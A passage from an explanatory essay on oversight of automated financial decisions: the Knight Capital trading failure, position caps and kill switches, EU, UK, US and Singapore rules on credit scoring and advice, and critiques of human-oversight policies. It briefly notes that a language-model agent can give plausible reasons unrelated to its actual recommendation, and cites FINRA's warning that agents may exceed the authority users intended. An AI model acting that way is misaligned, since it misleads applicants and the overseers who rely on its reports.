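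More jurors would reduce the noise, but experts are hard to recruit. Despite wide publicity, only about 20 people completed the newer app's full process, and the best data came from sessions in which an organiser sat with a maintainer. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* described the jury data for that round as even sparser and weaker than before. The operators accept only comparisons with strong written reasons, which may improve quality but reduces the number of comparisons they can use.

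A fund that used this method would have one advantage over Deep Funding, because its investments eventually succeed or fail. It could choose a model now using its partners' comparisons, and check years later how well those comparisons had predicted which investments succeeded.

### Limits for decisions too fast to review

People can't review trades that software makes in fractions of a second, so they have to set limits beforehand. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when those limits don't work. Its order router, the program that sends orders to the market, still contained an old function that nobody was supposed to use. In late July 2012 the firm incorrectly installed new code in the router.

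According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, some orders triggered the old function on 1 August, and the router stopped detecting when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's finding that Knight was left with a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

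The cause was faulty code rather than a bad investment score, but a scoring model connected directly to the market could do similar damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that nobody had designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A useful alert goes to a named person and pauses trading if that person doesn't respond within a few minutes.

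A *position cap* blocks any order that would take a holding above a set size. Knight had a tool that monitored risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm hadn't linked it to order entry, so orders continued after the firm passed its capital limits. Compliance Week reports that the SEC also faulted the controls at the last point before orders left the firm. If Knight's holding grew steadily, it passed $200 million in less than three minutes. A $200 million cap would have kept the holding to about 6% of its final size and, if the loss had shrunk in proportion, kept the loss to about $26 million.

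A *loss limit* halts trading once losses reach a set amount. It can catch a strategy that stays within its position cap but keeps losing money, perhaps because conditions have changed. It takes effect later than a position cap because prices have to move first. It can also make things worse if it automatically sells everything in a falling market, so a fund may prefer a limit that blocks new purchases and leaves the decision to sell to a person.

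The last protection is a stop that cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault, at an average of almost 900,000 every ten minutes. Staff should be able to stop the software before they understand what is wrong, using a control that doesn't depend on the faulty program. The firm should name several people who can use this control without asking permission, and time them in regular drills outside market hours.

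Automated lenders can use similar limits. If software normally approves $45 million of loans a day, a daily cap of $60 million would prevent a faulty update from causing it to approve several times that amount before anyone noticed.

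## What does the law require, and who answers for a delegated decision?

A firm that delegates a decision to software keeps its legal duties, but those duties depend on whose money is at stake. Consumers who are refused a loan can often demand reasons and, in Europe, a human review of the decision. Advisers' clients and fund investors rarely have such rights. The law protects them mainly by requiring firms to take care, give suitable advice and supervise their systems.

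| Relation | Main protection | Can the person demand human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender and borrower | Credit and data protection law | Often for consumers in the EU and UK, generally not in the US |
| Adviser and client | Duties of care, loyalty and suitability | Usually only if the contract allows it |
| Professional fund and its investors | The manager's duty to the fund, its contracts, and rules against misleading investors | Usually only if the contract allows it |

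### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender can make such a decision about an applicant only if it is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

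A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

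The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and the overall rate at which decisions match the score is a poor test. Suppose that 1,000 people apply at each of two banks, 100 of them with low scores, and both banks approve everyone else. One bank refuses 98 of the low-scoring applicants and the other refuses 70. Their decisions match the score 99.8% and 97% of the time. These rates look similar, even though a low score nearly determines the outcome at the first bank but not at the second.

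A lender that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. But EU data protection authorities had already warned against token human involvement in guidelines they adopted in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

It is less clear whether Article 22 helps a founder whom a venture fund turns down. A company has no rights under it, but a score based on the founder's career is about her, not only her company. She would still have to show that not getting the investment affects her as significantly as a refused loan affects a borrower.

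### An explanation the applicant can use

In another case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, contrary to the assessment.

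In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU held that such an applicant can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most applicants couldn't understand either. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

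A lender could tell an applicant that the model would have approved her if her debts had been €6,000 instead of €9,000. She could then point out that she had already repaid a €3,000 loan. Other applicants could learn from the same explanation which figure to change, so the lender should check that figure against bank records.

Explaining what was "actually applied" is easy with a points formula but harder with a language-model agent, which can write plausible reasons that had little to do with its recommendation. A lender that forwards those reasons without testing them may give the applicant an inaccurate account of how the decision was made.

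A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for most consumer loans up to €100,000, though it doesn't cover mortgages. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22, these apply even when the decision isn't solely automated, so the lender can't remove them by adding a loan officer to the process.

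Article 22 may change. In May 2026 the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data protection law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts stricter requirements on uses it lists as "high-risk". These include assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of what this covers.

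| Purpose of the system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Score a consumer for a loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Assess a company from its accounts | No |
| Assess an owner who backs her company's loan | No |
| Assess a consumer and set her interest rate in one process | Yes |
| Only set the interest rate, using an existing assessment | No |
| Decide whether an investor can borrow against her shares | No |
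| Monitor a borrower's risk after making the loan, for internal purposes | No |

The draft also says that buying shares is not an essential service, so systems that choose shares or startups generally fall outside this category. The guidelines aren't binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that regulators will use them as a benchmark.

A lender can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each loan, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate them. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling, so a similar consumer credit score is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

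The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply as "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan, so a human on the loop could be enough for some lenders.

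Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires the lender to show that its reviewers reduce errors.

Lenders have another year before these rules apply because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. This table gives the position in December 2026.

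| EU rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Now |
| Consumer Credit Directive, right to human review | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for credit scoring, including Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86, right to an explanation | Formally from 2 August 2026 |

Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could give lenders a reason not to update an old model, even when a shift in market conditions makes an update urgent. The strength of that incentive will depend largely on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a substantial modification.

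Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask a firm what role a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 86 itself, so the article probably has little practical effect on credit scoring yet. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Article 86 could eventually help a borrower whose lender used a score but left a real decision to an officer.

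### Reasons without review in the United States

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but federal credit law gives applicants no general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed consumer application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse-action notice* that states either the specific main reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from giving "you did not reach the required score" as a reason, and it has no exception for complex models.

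The official commentary also covers decisions that combine people and software. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender's stated reasons must come from the factors that the system scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but an officer refused the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a "gray band" that didn't settle the outcome and an officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that defers some decisions to officers therefore needs to record how each stage affected the result.

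Regulation B covers businesses too. A company with revenue above $1 million can get written reasons if it asks within 60 days of hearing the decision. A small American company can demand reasons from a lender, though giving them doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider. In the EU, the draft guidelines leave a similar company outside the AI Act's rules on credit scoring.

### Britain's new rules and Singapore's guidance

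Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a firm must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

Firms in Britain can now make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU instead prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. A refused borrower may not notice much difference, because she can ask for human intervention in both places.

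Singapore relies more on guidance. In 2018 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under these principles, firms are accountable for models they buy as well as models they build, and should give customers ways to appeal against AI-driven decisions and ask for reviews.

In November 2025 the authority proposed more detailed guidelines on AI risk. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and each firm would keep an inventory of how it uses AI. The firm would assess each use by its possible impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it, then apply stronger controls where the risk is greater. This resembles the delegation rule described earlier, since a model that approves thousands of loans would need more oversight than a small internal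 tool.

### Advisers, brokers and funds

An American investment adviser has a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to put the client's interests ahead of its own. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes understanding the client's goals, giving advice in her best interest and monitoring her investments to the extent the relationship requires. The client can agree to a narrower service but can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

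An adviser can offer a fully automated service, with no person checking each recommendation, if the questions it asks, the advice it gives and its supervision of the software meet its general fiduciary duty. The SEC proposed specific rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software in 2023 but withdrew them in June 2025, so the general duty is still the main rule.

EU law is more explicit about who answers for an automated recommendation. Under the rules that accompany MiFID II, the EU's investment services directive, a firm must check that personal advice suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. A client who loses money on unsuitable advice therefore doesn't have to show that a human adviser made the mistake.

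American brokers answer to FINRA, an industry body that the SEC oversees. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended or reason in ways that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict them. The report created no new rules, but FINRA's existing rules require firms to have a reasonable system of supervision whatever technology they use.

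In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), an American appeals court treated a private fund, rather than its individual investors, as the adviser's client. The adviser must not mislead the investors, but they have no general right to make it reconsider a trade. A professional investor is expected to negotiate for information and read the fund's documents before investing.

The SEC has penalised investment managers for mishandling faults in their models and controls. In 2011 AXA Rosenberg paid clients $217 million for losses from a coding error in its investment model, plus a $25 million penalty, after senior staff concealed the error. In 2025 Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties over weaknesses that let staff change its models without proper checks. The firm had known about the weaknesses since 2019 but left them unfixed for years. An employee's unauthorised changes cost some funds and accounts about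 $165 million, which the firm repaid.

Neither firm got into trouble merely because a model made a bad forecast. A manager can lose money without breaking the law if it is honest about its method and takes reasonable care. Investors who want a person to approve every large trade should therefore write that into the contract, because the general duty of care is unlikely to require it.

### Can an oversight rule make matters worse?

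In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say, without improving the algorithm or asking whether it should use one.

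Article 22 of the GDPR can similarly tempt lenders to put a person in the process, because its restrictions on automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. A borrower could end up with fewer GDPR rights after a brief human review than after none. The SCHUFA ruling and the Consumer Credit Directive reduce this problem. The AI Act avoids part of it, since human involvement doesn't change whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk.

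Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it. A large lender could meet the evidence requirement by running the randomised test of reviewers described earlier and publishing the results or giving them to its regulator.

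Green's argument applies less well to private funds. Their investors chose them and can often leave, whereas people can't choose another government to assess their benefits. A venture fund would also need decades to produce the evidence the argument requires. But Green's basic objection still applies when a fund advertises human oversight to reassure investors. If the partners approve everything the software proposes, the oversight may be useless and the advertising misleading.

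His argument is weaker against human review in general. Some reviewers improve decisions when they have information the software lacks, and removing a poor reviewer doesn't fix a model that performs badly. His evidence supports testing oversight before relying on it, rather than letting software make the final decision by default.

### Blame without control

Another danger is that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

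One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane they had rarely flown by hand at that altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then disconnected at the hardest moment.

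The loan officer in the earlier example, who has six minutes for each of her 60 daily files, is in a similar position. If the software is wrong about 5% of the files, it makes three errors a day. If she catches one of them, she signs two wrong decisions a day, or 440 in a working year of 220 days. Her signature makes each one look like her own mistake, although managers chose the model and set her caseload.

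The lender can judge the reviewer fairly only if it considers what she could have done. She is at fault if she ignores an obvious contradiction in a file, but if she misses something that would have taken an hour to find, the fault lies mainly with whoever gave her six minutes. The law doesn't always distinguish these cases well, but the duty in Article 26 to provide authority and support gives regulators a basis for asking what she could have done.

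### What a named decision-maker is for

Despite these arguments, there are still good reasons to have a named person answer for a decision. A borrower needs someone who can hear new evidence and change the result, and a court or regulator needs someone who can explain why the firm acted as it did. Software can send reasons and even reconsider an application, but a firm can't discipline it, and a court can't question it under oath. These reasons apply whether or not people predict defaults more accurately than software.

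Letting applicants contest decisions can also help reviewers find the cases with mistakes. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of mistakes in their files. Reviewing every refusal at $300 a case would cost $300,000. If 60 applicants contest their refusals, including 30 of those 50, reviewing only their cases costs $18,000 and could correct most of the mistakes. The other 20 wronged applicants get no help, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence to complain, so the lender should also check a random sample.

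The officer who hears a challenge to a decision may be able to correct the file without having any power over the model's cut-off. Responsibility for the cut-off belongs to someone who can change it, pay for more reviewers or stop the software.

In outline, Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires banks and many other financial firms to assign responsibility for parts of the business to named senior managers. If a firm breaks the rules in one manager's area, the regulator can act against her only if it shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A manager who launched a lending model without testing it would have trouble meeting that standard. One who tested it, limited the possible losses and stopped using it promptly when it failed would have a good defence, even if the loans went bad.
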